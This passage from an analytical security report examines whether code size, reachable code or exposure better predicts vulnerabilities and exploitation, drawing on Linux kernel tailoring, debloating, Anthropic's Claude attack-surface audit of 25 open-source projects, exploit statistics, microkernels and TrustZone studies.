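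An attacker who controls one program can reach about 40 percent of the standard kernel, so the six-million-line total overstates the code available to that attacker by a factor of 2.5. The kernel's configuration makes an even bigger difference. Kurmus and colleagues recommend stating the configuration with any line count for Linux.

One of the flaws that tailoring would have removed was in Linux's code for RDS, a network protocol. The code didn't check that an address supplied by a program lay outside the kernel's own memory, a mistake like the door lock's missing address check. Most machines never used RDS, but on many of them Linux would load the code as soon as any program requested it. An attacker with an ordinary account could therefore load it and use the flaw to take over the machine.

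Tailoring the kernel also left less code within an attacker's reach than isolating its loadable modules, the optional parts such as RDS, would have. Other researchers had proposed such isolation to stop a break-in to one module from spreading. Kurmus and colleagues calculate that even if it worked perfectly, an attacker in the web server could still reach 2,064,526 lines of the standard kernel, nearly five times as many as in the tailored one.

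They repeated their measurements with a more elaborate formula, which squares the difference in length between each pair of functions linked by a call and adds up the results. This formula gave reductions of 81 and 72 percent for the web server, and they take the similarity to the earlier results as a sign that the measure is robust. But both formulas use the same line counts, so their agreement cannot show whether either one tracks the risk of attack.

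### Which code had the vulnerabilities?

In each comparison in the 2013 study, tailoring removed a larger share of the lines than of the past vulnerabilities. The web server's tailored kernel had 0.38 functions with a past CVE per thousand lines, compared with 0.10 in the code left out. (According to the study's text, vulnerabilities per function were lower in the tailored kernel, but by its own figures they were higher.) BoringSSL's developers had a similar experience when they deleted most of OpenSSL.

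Kurmus and colleagues suspect that the CVE records are biased, because people test and audit popular code more. They also cite earlier research that found far more bugs in drivers than elsewhere in the kernel, and many drivers are rarely used. If they are right, the real benefit of tailoring is larger than the CVE figures suggest.

Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017) found in *Lock-in-Pop* that the kernel paths popular applications use every day contain significantly fewer security bugs than less-used paths. They designed a sandbox around this finding and report that it prevented programs from triggering unknown kernel bugs significantly better than three competing designs.

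The two findings seem to conflict because the tailored kernel, which consists of features that the server uses, had more vulnerabilities per line than the rest. But most functions in that kernel never ran during the trace, and the kRazor measurements can separate the used functions from the unused ones. The table gives the number of functions per thousand lines that had a past CVE, calculated from the figures in Kurmus and colleagues.

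| Program | Functions the program used | Unused functions in the same files | All other reachable functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH server | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| MySQL | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Clock synchronisation | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Virtual machine manager | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

For all four programs, the highest rate is in the middle column. A plausible explanation is that everyday use exposes bugs in functions that run constantly, while the rarely used functions beside them get less of this testing but security researchers still study them because they belong to important features. Code further away may have fewer vulnerabilities, or nobody may have searched it thoroughly. The four rows are not independent, because the programs share one kernel and one list of 262 functions with past CVEs.

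This would explain why the method of removal matters so much. kRazor can block single functions, and when it did, past vulnerabilities fell about as much as lines of code. Vulnerabilities fell by 70 percent and lines by 75 percent for the SSH server, and by 86 and 81 percent for MySQL. A method that removes code in larger blocks has to keep many unused functions because they share a block with functions that are needed.

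*KASR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reports a gap like the one in the 2013 study. KASR works from a hypervisor, beneath the operating system, and removes execute permission from every page of kernel memory that went unused in training runs. It also disables start-up code once the machine has started. These measures cut executable pages by 64 percent but removed only 40 percent of the past CVEs. If the system needs any function on a page, KASR must leave the whole page executable, including any functions the system doesn't need.

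KASR slowed the machine by less than 1 percent on average, and needs neither the kernel's source code nor changes to it. But the owner must trust the training runs, as with kRazor, and also the hypervisor, to which KASR adds about 1,200 lines.

### Sandboxes and the kernel beneath them

The number of system calls that a sandbox permits is a poor measure of how much kernel code remains exposed. Linux's seccomp facility lets a program permanently give up most system calls. The kRazor study points out that even the strictest useful policy, which allows a program only to read and write a file that is already open, leaves the amount of exposed kernel code unclear. The "file" might be on a disk in any of several formats, or it might be a network connection, and each leads to different kernel functions.

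*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) measured how much host kernel code ran under ordinary Linux containers, which share the host's kernel, and under two systems meant to isolate programs more strongly. Google's gVisor handles many system calls in a separate process, and Amazon's Firecracker gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Although both systems move work out of the host kernel, both executed substantially more host kernel code than programs running directly on Linux did.

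Measuring the amount of kernel code executed makes the stronger sandboxes look worse because it counts code that runs on the sandbox's behalf the same as code that the attacker controls. A hostile program inside gVisor cannot itself make most of the kernel requests that gVisor makes. It has to take over gVisor's process before it can choose them freely, and a program inside Firecracker has to break out of a virtual machine first. A fair comparison would report how much code is within reach in each system at the start and how much is within reach after the first barrier fails.

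### Removing code from applications

Kernel tailoring is a form of debloating, which means removing code that a given deployment does not need. Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis tried debloating on four popular PHP web applications in *Less is More* (2019). They recorded which code ran as they used each application, then deleted files or functions that had not run. The applications still worked and were about 46 percent smaller, and the deleted code had contained tens of past vulnerabilities.

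These counts, like those for the Linux kernels, are retrospective. They cover known flaws that the smaller program would have avoided, and most users would already have had fixes for those. The benefit for undiscovered flaws could be larger or smaller.

Brown and Pande raised a different objection in *Is Less Really More?* (2019). An attacker who has corrupted a program's memory often cannot insert new code, but can make the program jump between short fragments of its existing code, called gadgets, that together do what the attacker wants. Many debloating researchers counted the gadgets they had removed and treated the reduction as a gain in security. Brown and Pande showed that a program can lose most of its gadgets and still contain all that an attacker needs. Debloating sometimes even introduced new gadgets useful to an attacker, because changing a program changes the machine code the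 compiler produces for the rest. They proposed judging the remaining gadgets by how useful they are to an attacker.

Gadgets also reveal a weakness in call graphs, which show only where execution can go while the program behaves as written. An attacker who controls where the program jumps can use code that no normal call could reach, as long as it is in executable memory. Deleting unreachable code can therefore have some value even on the exposure view. New gadgets are a smaller problem than a new vulnerability, because they help only an attacker who has already found a way to corrupt memory.

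### Claude's search of 25 projects

Tracing starts from what a program uses, while another approach starts from what the program's owner intends to expose. Rohlf's *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes using AI models to map reachable code, then remove or restrict whatever a deployment does not need to expose. Rohlf argues that this can make unknown flaws less severe, which fixing known flaws does not do.

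The pace of repairs somewhat supports this argument. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent, of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed to open-source projects.

Claude examined 25 widely used projects with more than five million lines of code in five languages. It listed over 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of which affected a security control (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Anthropic sorted the projects into public services, services that require a login, and private tools for an operator's own network.

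Claude reported 493 issues of three kinds: code that was reachable under the default settings but served no purpose there, complex or sensitive code that ran before the security check instead of after it, and combinations of settings that weakened a protection.

All 11 projects that require a login unintentionally exposed code to strangers. Constantin reports 93 unnecessary points of exposure before login in these projects, and 37 places where the software ran code or saved information before the user logged in. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, adds that Anthropic did not consider the findings in this group immediately exploitable on their own.

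Claude found 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings that the software accepted without an error or warning, and 94 of them switched off a security control. In one project, an administrator could require every client to prove its identity with a certificate. For 21 years, the project also had a setting that was meant only to delay that check but instead cancelled it, so the server accepted anyone.

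Four unrelated projects shared another fault. An administrator could ban a computer by name, but the server looked up the names of connecting computers only if a separate setting was on. With that setting off, the server compared the banned name with a numerical address, so the two never matched and the banned computer got in.

A line count does not detect configuration faults. Suppose a server has 1,500 lines of code that users can reach without logging in. If a pair of settings disabled the login check, that figure would more than double to 3,100, but the program's length would stay the same. A call graph would also miss the problem if the analyst marked the login check as a barrier without testing it under those settings.

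OpenSSH has a strong reputation for security, but Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code in it that anyone could reach before logging in. The code handled keys for ML-DSA-44, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. It was reachable even when an administrator had excluded the algorithm, because OpenSSH processed the client's key before checking whether it allowed that type.

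Anthropic supplied patches, and OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check ahead of the processing. Pogorelec reports that Claude then found two gaps in the fix, one of which let a visitor lie about the type of key.

The work also needs repeating, because the code that a program needs to expose changes over time. Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing*, reports that version 10.6 switched on the post-quantum algorithm and switched off an old form of data compression.

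Constantin quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who said of the project that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works". The published figures do not test that claim, because they count exposed code and unsafe settings rather than break-ins prevented or vulnerabilities in the exposed code. They also do not show how many administrators use the 94 combinations. Usage is important because unused combinations do no harm, so one common combination could matter more than all the others together.

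### Does reachability predict vulnerabilities better?

The main argument for counting reachable code is that an exploit has to make the flawed function run. The kRazor study checked this against four old kernel flaws with public exploits. With its strictest lists of allowed code, the tool would have detected attacks on three of the flaws from any of the programs tested, and on the fourth from the SSH server or MySQL. With lists that allowed whole files, it would have missed attacks on two of the four completely.

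Whether the amount of reachable code predicts the number of vulnerabilities is a separate question, which the 2013 figures can roughly test. In the standard kernel for the web server, the 40 percent of lines that one program could reach contained 57 percent of the functions with past CVEs, or about twice as many per line as the rest of the code. Reachability was therefore a better predictor here than file length was in Firefox, where file length saved reviewers almost no reading.

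Part of this advantage comes from how people define and look for vulnerabilities. A bug that only an administrator can trigger may never get a CVE number, because an administrator already controls the machine. Hansteen relays that OpenSSH's developers dismiss many AI-generated bug reports because the bugs have no security impact under a realistic threat model. Researchers also prefer to search code that an attacker can reach. If reachability affects which bugs are recorded as vulnerabilities, it will predict where recorded vulnerabilities appear even if programmers make mistakes at the same rate everywhere.

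The other 43 percent of the functions were outside this attacker's reach, but some may have been open to other attackers, such as one who can plug in a malicious device. An analyst who modeled the wrong attacker would have missed those functions, while a total line count would have included them.

None of these studies measured both total and reachable code in many different systems and compared how well each predicted later vulnerabilities. There are stronger reasons to use reachable code, and it is clearly more useful for deciding whether a particular flaw matters or whether deleting particular code will help. But it has not yet been shown to be better than total size for choosing between two systems. The two measures will often agree, since large programs tend to have more reachable code.

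Anthropic's 25 projects would be a good place to run the missing test. Researchers could count each project's total and reachable lines now, search all the code with equal effort per line, and see which count better predicts the number of exploitable flaws found. They could also check what share of those flaws was in code that Claude had marked as needlessly exposed. If that code made up 5 percent of the lines but contained 20 percent of the exploitable flaws, closing it off would improve security far more than deleting the same number of lines at random.

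## Which vulnerabilities do attackers exploit?

Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed vulnerabilities. If they chose at random, a system with twice as many vulnerabilities would have about twice as many exploited ones, and any relationship between code size and vulnerabilities would also hold for break-ins. But if they choose by exposure or by the value of the target, a large system could go years without a break-in while a small one suffered several.

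### From disclosure to attack

VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploit code for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. In 2025, the company also added 884 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and 47.7 percent of these had 2025 CVE numbers.

| Stage reached in 2025 | Vulnerabilities | Share of those disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the CVE catalogue | 48,150 | 100% |
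| Somebody wrote exploit code | 10,480 | 22% |
| Somebody reported an attack | about 420 | 0.9% |

The 22 percent figure is probably too high, because much of the recent growth in exploits comes from AI-generated code, some of which does not work. The 0.9 percent figure will rise, because attackers often start exploiting a vulnerability long after its disclosure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that the company added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. Of these, 148 (30 percent) had been public for more than a year before anyone reported an attack.

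Attackers can also exploit a vulnerability before it, or an exploit for it, is published. For 29 percent of the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026), the evidence of exploitation dates from the day of publication or earlier. About a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs must have had their own exploit code.

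Counts of exploited vulnerabilities vary widely between organisations. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495, while Recorded Future (2026), another security company, counted 215. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat analysts counted 141 in the first eight months. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known catalogue, which generally lists a vulnerability only if the owners of affected systems can do something about it. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as bait, and these attracted attacks on 61 of its 495 vulnerabilities. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

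Organisations that can't fix everything at once also use forecasts to decide what to patch first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. Its scores come from a model trained on past attacks, so they are not independent evidence of what attackers do.

### Do exploits favour larger functions?

Ray, Younis and colleagues (2016), in *To Fear or Not to Fear That is the Question*, looked for features of vulnerable code that make an exploit more likely. They studied 183 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and the Apache web server, 82 of which had an exploit in the Exploit Database, a public collection of attack code. They compared the vulnerable functions in the two groups on eight measures, including size. The measures showed some potential for telling the groups apart, but they concluded that predicting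 exploits is harder than predicting vulnerabilities and will require measures based on knowledge of security.

This is weak support for the view that code size predicts exploitable vulnerabilities. In the sample, 45 percent of the vulnerabilities had exploits, but attackers use only around 1 percent of all disclosed vulnerabilities. Suppose a model caught 80 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others. About three in four of its flags would be correct in a sample like this one, but only about one in 25 if attackers used 1 percent of the vulnerabilities. An entry in the Exploit Database also shows only that somebody wrote attack code, perhaps a researcher demonstrating the flaw. The sample covers just two programs, both well known and open source, which may not be typical.

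### Attacks on six million computers

*Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (Nayak, Marino and colleagues, 2014) used records of attacks instead of exploit code. The records came from nearly 300 million reports that Symantec's security software sent the company from 6.3 million computers over four years. The study covered Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader, and counted an attack only if the computer had the targeted product installed, which left 20.9 million attacks.

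Attackers had used about 15 percent of the known vulnerabilities in these four products, and no more than 35 percent in any single version. The share was far lower across all products. Symantec had attack signatures for 2.3 percent of the vulnerabilities in the US database (1,406 of 61,387). *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) gives similar figures from the same company (1,277 of 49,599). Part of the gap must come from Symantec's focus on Windows computers, but the gap also fits the idea that attackers concentrate on products with many users.

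Windows grew from about 30 million lines in Windows 2000 to more than 50 million in Vista and Windows 7. Nayak and colleagues saw no apparent correlation between the size of a Windows version and its number of known vulnerabilities, and the number exploited followed a different trend from both. Attackers exploited 73 vulnerabilities in the second service pack of Windows XP and only 15 in the first service pack of the larger Windows 7. They had less time to attack Windows 7, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since 90 percent of the exploits the researchers could date had appeared within 94 days of disclosure. A more likely cause is that newer versions had defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses in memory.

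Nayak and colleagues also proposed a new measure, the exercised attack surface, which is the number of different vulnerabilities that attackers try on one computer in one month. The average for a product is

A = Σ n(h, m) / M

where n(h, m) is the number of the product's vulnerabilities that attackers tried on computer h in month m, and M is the total number of months that all the computers had the product installed. If ten computers run a program for a year, M is 120. If attackers try two vulnerabilities on one of them in March and one in May, A is 3/120, or 0.025. Repeating the March attacks a thousand times would not change the figure, because it measures the variety of attacks and not their volume.

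A simpler measure in the same study is the share of computers with a product that experienced at least one attack on it.

| Product | Exploited vulnerabilities | Share of known ones | Computers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 8 | 29 | 13% | 0.04% |
| Adobe Reader 9 | 29 | 11% | 24.2% |
| Adobe Reader 10 | 13 | 8% | 0.02% |
| Windows XP, service pack 3 | 58 | 13% | 4.7% |
| Windows 7, service pack 1 | 15 | 7% | 0.4% |

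Internet Explorer 8 and Reader 9 had the same number of exploited vulnerabilities, but a computer with Reader 9 was about 600 times as likely to be attacked through it as a computer with Internet Explorer 8 was through that browser. Reader is far smaller than Windows, yet applications accounted for most of the average exercised attack surface, and Reader contributed much more of it than Internet Explorer or Office did.

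Adobe made Reader 10 safer by adding code, in the form of a sandbox. Its average exercised attack surface was about a thousand times lower than Reader 9's. The sandbox may not account for the whole difference, because criminals at the time bought ready-made kits with a few reliable exploits and had little reason to write new ones while so many people still ran Reader 9. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, describes a similar problem with Internet Explorer 7 in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*. Attacks fell after its release, but Microsoft had added a sandbox and removed several old components at the same time.

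The study also tested the exposure view's advice to disable components. Six of the ten most attacked Windows vulnerabilities were in components that users could disable. Disabling them would have prevented 67 percent of attacks if the vulnerability behind the Conficker worm is excluded and only the other nine are counted. However, Conficker's vulnerability accounted for 17.9 million of the 18.1 million attacks, and users could not disable the component it was in, so the precaution would have prevented less than 1 percent of the total.

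All these figures describe attempts that Symantec's software blocked. The reports did not show whether the owner had already patched the vulnerability, so many of the attacks might have failed anyway. People who install security software may also be more careful than others.

### Zero-days by type of product

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Zero-days are good evidence of what attackers want, because finding one usually takes more effort than reusing a published flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days for 2025.

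| Type of product | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Operating systems, including 15 on phones | 39 |
| Security and networking products for businesses | 21 |
| Other business software | 22 |
| Browsers and other products for end users | 8 |

Operating systems have the most exploited vulnerabilities and are among the largest programs in existence, which gives some support to the view that code size predicts exploitation. Browsers are evidence against it, because they also have millions of lines of code and process material from any website a user visits, but they made up less than a tenth of exploited vulnerabilities, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' defences are working, though they add that attackers have become better at hiding.

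Attackers are interested in operating systems largely because of their privileges, which can offer a way out of a browser's sandbox. All the sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues examined went through components of a particular operating system or device, such as the software for the graphics chips in many Android phones, and none worked against the browser's sandbox in general. The vulnerable code was useful to attackers because of its privileges and because the browser could reach it.

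An attack on a well-protected phone may need three or more vulnerabilities in a row, and each one adds to the count of exploited vulnerabilities. Better barriers can therefore raise the count while making break-ins harder.

The ranking changes when all exploited vulnerabilities are counted rather than only zero-days. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 163 in content management systems (software for running websites), 68 in network edge devices, 44 in operating systems and 40 in server software in the first half of 2026. Many of the 163 were in plugins for WordPress, the most popular content management system. A plugin is much smaller than an operating system, but it runs on a public website where anyone can send it requests. An advocate of the size view could reply that the plugins together contain a great deal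 of code. The number is limited evidence for either side, though, because it began to climb when three WordPress security companies started issuing CVE numbers for plugins on a large scale.

AI products are a newer target. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited vulnerabilities in them during the same half-year. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, stole login credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. VulnCheck suggests that attackers target AI products because companies give these products access to sensitive data and important systems.

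### Network edge devices as a test case

Network edge devices are the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways between an organisation's network and the internet. They are exposed, because strangers can send them data, and privileged, because everything that enters or leaves the network passes through them. They were the most frequent target in VulnCheck's 2025 data, accounting for 181 of the 884 exploited vulnerabilities.

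Just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state-sponsored espionage groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances. Most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers, so an intruder can stay undetected for a long time. Many of the flaws were basic, such as failing to check input or a user's permissions, which also supports the quality view. Attackers can often exploit such mistakes reliably without the difficult work of corrupting a program's memory.

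VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) shows that different attackers target different devices. Botnet operators hijack thousands of machines to use together, so even a neglected home router is useful to them. They were known to target 35 of the 181 vulnerabilities, and at least 21 of those 35 were in products that were no longer supported, or probably no longer supported, by their makers. Ransomware gangs need a way into a company that can pay a ransom, and the seven vulnerabilities they used were all in business equipment such as Fortinet firewalls. None of the seven was a known botnet target.

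Exposure, privilege, neglect and the value of the target help explain why attackers choose these devices. Code size could still play a part, because edge devices often run a whole operating system and a web server, but VulnCheck's data do not include firmware sizes. A fair test would compare edge devices with each other, so that exposure and privilege were similar, and check whether those with more code had more exploited vulnerabilities per year on sale.

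Other evidence for exposure has a similar gap. Of the 215 exploited vulnerabilities that Recorded Future identified, attackers could use 142, or about two-thirds, over a network without logging in. Many unexploited vulnerabilities are also exposed in this way, and without knowing what proportion, we can't calculate how much this exposure raises the risk.

### Has AI changed what attackers exploit?

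Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

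Most of the growth came from vulnerabilities that already had a fix, which rose from about three a month to seven. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In May 2026, Google also described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it on a wide scale.

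Despite these increases, attackers are not using a larger share of the vulnerabilities that people disclose. VulnCheck divides the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The result peaked at 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4 percent by the first half of 2026. On Google's narrower count the share also fell, from 0.26 percent in 2025 to about 0.21 percent in 2026, using CISA's September figure of just over 67,000 new CVEs, which Greig reports. (The real fall may be slightly smaller, because Google's count stops in August and CISA's may not.)

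The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall simply because AI finds thousands of flaws that no attacker would bother with, so a falling share doesn't make anyone safer if the number of attacks still rises. Attackers have also become quicker. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose by about 70 percent, far less than the 10- to 100-fold change in attackers' abilities that Dai Zovi supposed. The figures stop in August 2026, and attackers may not yet have exploited the most recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

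The vulnerabilities that AI finds seem to be more useful to attackers. According to Mascellino, half of those that Google classed as probably AI-discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Google rated 58 percent of the probably AI-discovered group as medium risk and 39 percent as low, compared with 28 and 69 percent of the rest, which leaves about 3 percent of each group above medium. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything.

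So far this has not led attackers to favour AI-found vulnerabilities. VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. One of the 14 was a flaw that an AI agent from Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. It let attackers run commands without logging in, and Google saw one group use it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. The product was exposed and privileged, much like an edge device.

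### What exploit records miss

Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities leave out attacks that nobody notices. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes a study of about 20 zero-days in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for only a few dozen. A spy who uses an exploit a few dozen times, against carefully chosen victims, has a good chance of staying out of every catalogue. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is too low because owners have few ways to detect an intruder there.

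Even a conspicuous attack can go unrecorded if the vulnerability has no CVE number. Exploit code for one D-Link router had been public since 2015, but the flaw got its number only in 2025, after a security group detected attacks. VulnCheck assigned numbers in this way to 18 of its 181 edge-device vulnerabilities. CISA's catalogue includes only 43 of the 181, probably partly because many of the products have no fix, some sell mainly outside the United States, and federal agencies rarely use home routers. A researcher who relied on CISA's list would underestimate the danger of old equipment.

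The opposite problem is that systems can look safe because few people attack them. The number of exploited vulnerabilities on record for a system is roughly

R = V × u × d

where V is the number of vulnerabilities in the system, u is the share that attackers use, and d is the share of those that somebody detects and reports. Take two systems with 200 vulnerabilities each. If attackers use 15 percent of the vulnerabilities in the popular one and defenders notice 90 percent of those, its record will show 27. If attackers use 1 percent in the obscure one and defenders notice half, the expected number is one, and the chance of a spotless record is better than one in three. The two systems are equally flawed. If the obscure one later guards something that a government or a criminal gang badly wants, u will rise, and its clean history will be no guide to what happens next.

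## Have small trusted computing bases been broken less often?

None of the studies discussed below compares small trusted systems with large ones that do the same job, come from equally careful teams and face equally determined attackers. That comparison would be the most direct test of the size view. None of the studies assigned designs at random either. One estimates how a smaller kernel would have changed the effects of known Linux flaws. The rest record what people found when they attacked or reviewed trusted code that its builders had meant to keep small.

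### Linux's critical flaws on a microkernel

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that counted as critical in late 2017 (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10). For each one, they assessed what an attacker could have achieved if the same features had run on a microkernel such as seL4.

In Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code run inside the kernel with full control of the machine, so a flaw in any of them can expose everything. On a microkernel, each runs as a separate program with only the privileges it needs. The whole operating system may be no shorter, but each application depends on much less of it. The Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code at the time, and the seL4 microkernel had about 9,000, though an application on seL4 also depends on the separate programs it uses.

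Biggs and colleagues imagined a replacement operating system with all of Linux's functions, running a flawless application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. Two of them judged each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. They always assumed the worst effect that the CVE entry allowed.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
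| Application unaffected | 33 | 29% |
| Application unaffected if the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service from working | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

(The table leaves out three vulnerabilities with too little information to judge.)

One flaw in the first row was in a driver for wireless accessories. A malformed packet could make the driver copy far too much data into the kernel's memory, which might let the sender take over the machine. On a microkernel, the sender would gain control of the driver, which could do little except communicate with the Wi-Fi program. A flaw in the last row was in a phone's touchscreen driver. That driver needed a hardware connection that also let it rewrite the phone's start-up firmware, so an attacker could take control before any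 kernel started, even a verified one.

Biggs and colleagues stress that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical. Someone protecting the application's data might care more that 48 of the 112 flaws (43 percent) would still let an attacker read or alter it. Of the 43 flaws in the fourth row, 27 threaten the application's integrity but not its confidentiality. Subtracting those 27 from the 48 leaves 21 flaws (19 percent of all 112) that could directly reveal a secret.

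The study counts the flaws that a redesign would remove but not those it would introduce. A full replacement for Linux would need a great deal of new code, and programmers could make mistakes in the messages between its parts. This omission matters less for takeovers of the whole machine than for attacks on the application's own data. If all 112 flaws could lead to a takeover on Linux and only five could on the new system, the new system would need about 22 times as many flaws of the same mix to have as many that allow a takeover. For attacks on the application's data, 2.3 times as many would be enough.

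The sample is also uneven. It goes back to 1999, but 74 of the 115 vulnerabilities have CVE numbers from 2016 or 2017, so it mostly reflects what people found and reported in those two years. The results also depend on the judgement of researchers with a stake in the answer, since Heiser's group built seL4. In one of the study's worked examples, a file-system flaw can only deny service, because a careful application would have encrypted its files, but in the full list of results the same flaw also threatens confidentiality and integrity. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge assuming that applications are designed to distrust the rest of the system, though few are.

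The results are better evidence for dividing up privileges than for small size itself. The 33 flaws in the first row become harmless because the driver can no longer access the kernel's memory, and a kernel of 100,000 lines could enforce that restriction too. Size matters more directly for the 12 flaws in the second row, because in 2018 formal verification was realistic only for a very small kernel.

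### Hypervisors of different sizes

Hypervisors and the programs that imitate hardware for virtual machines seem natural to compare, because they do related jobs and vary widely in size. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) puts Xen at about 200,000 lines, three times what Martins and Pinto measured for a stripped-down build. QEMU, which imitates a wide range of devices, is much larger. Amazon's Firecracker is smaller because it offers each virtual machine only a few simple devices.

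| | QEMU | Xen | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size in lines | Over a million | 67,000 to 200,000 | Tens of thousands |
| Main language | C | C | Rust |
| First public release | 2003 | 2003 | 2018 |
| Years open to outside scrutiny | 23 | 23 | 8 |

Firecracker should have the fewest CVEs under all four views of security, because it has the least code, exposes the fewest features to a hostile virtual machine, is written in a memory-safe language and has the narrowest channels to the outside. It has also had the least time to accumulate entries. Even large differences in CVE counts therefore could not show how much code size contributed. The flaws would also differ in their consequences, since a flaw in Xen can expose every virtual machine on the computer, while QEMU usually runs as an ordinary process that an administrator can sandbox.

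A fairer test would compare versions of the same program. Researchers could compile QEMU with fewer and fewer devices and check which of its past flaws remain in each version, much as Blessing and colleagues did with the two copies of OpenSSL.

### The secure side of a phone

Most phones contain a small trusted system that works like the door lock's chip. Arm's TrustZone hardware splits the processor into a normal side, which runs Android, and a secure side, which handles jobs such as storing keys, approving payments and protecting films from copying. In *SoK*, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues collected 207 bug reports about the secure-side systems of Qualcomm, Huawei and other makers, mostly from 2013 to mid-2018. Of these reports, 124 had CVE numbers. The secure-side systems are several orders of magnitude smaller than an ordinary operating system.

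| System | CVEs, 2013 to 2018 | Critical | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone systems | 124 | 53 | 43% |
| Linux | 1,647 | 242 | 15% |
| VxWorks | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| FreeRTOS | 13 | 0 | 0% |

VxWorks and FreeRTOS are operating systems for embedded devices, and Cerdeira and colleagues consider them about as complex as the TrustZone systems. (Biggs and colleagues used the same threshold for "critical" but found only 115 such flaws in Linux over a longer period, so the two studies must have counted differently.)

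Linux had far more vulnerabilities in total, as the size view predicts, but far fewer per line of code. Qualcomm's system alone had 92 CVEs, about one-eighteenth of Linux's total. If Linux was a thousand times as long, Qualcomm's system had about 56 times as many known vulnerabilities per line.

Cerdeira and colleagues conclude that TrustZone systems are developed less robustly than ordinary operating systems. However, that conclusion depends heavily on Qualcomm, whose system accounts for 52 of the critical vulnerabilities. At most two of the other 32 entries are critical, a smaller share than for Linux. Cerdeira and colleagues warn that Qualcomm may simply have reported its flaws more diligently.

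Many of the flaws were ordinary failures to check input, such as buffer overflows. The secure-side systems also mostly lacked or badly implemented defences that had long been standard elsewhere, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses.

A series of published exploits shows how much damage this could do on a phone with a Qualcomm chip. Starting from an ordinary Android app, an attacker could take over a media service that was allowed to communicate with the secure side, then a copy-protection program on the secure side, and finally the secure side's kernel. The small trusted system also gave attackers another way into the larger one. They could go straight from the copy-protection program into Android's Linux kernel, because Qualcomm's system let any secure-side program access Android's memory.

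The secure side also depends on code outside its own operating system. Firmware with even greater privileges runs beneath it, and in four of the systems that Cerdeira and colleagues studied, this firmware derives from Arm's reference version. *CCX* (2026) counts about 593,000 lines in one recent copy of that firmware, 143,000 of them in a cryptographic library. CCX is a design for running Intel-style enclaves on Arm processors, and it adds only 4,462 lines to the firmware. Rival designs add more to theirs, but the ranking changes when all the trusted code is counted.

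### Enclaves and what crosses their border

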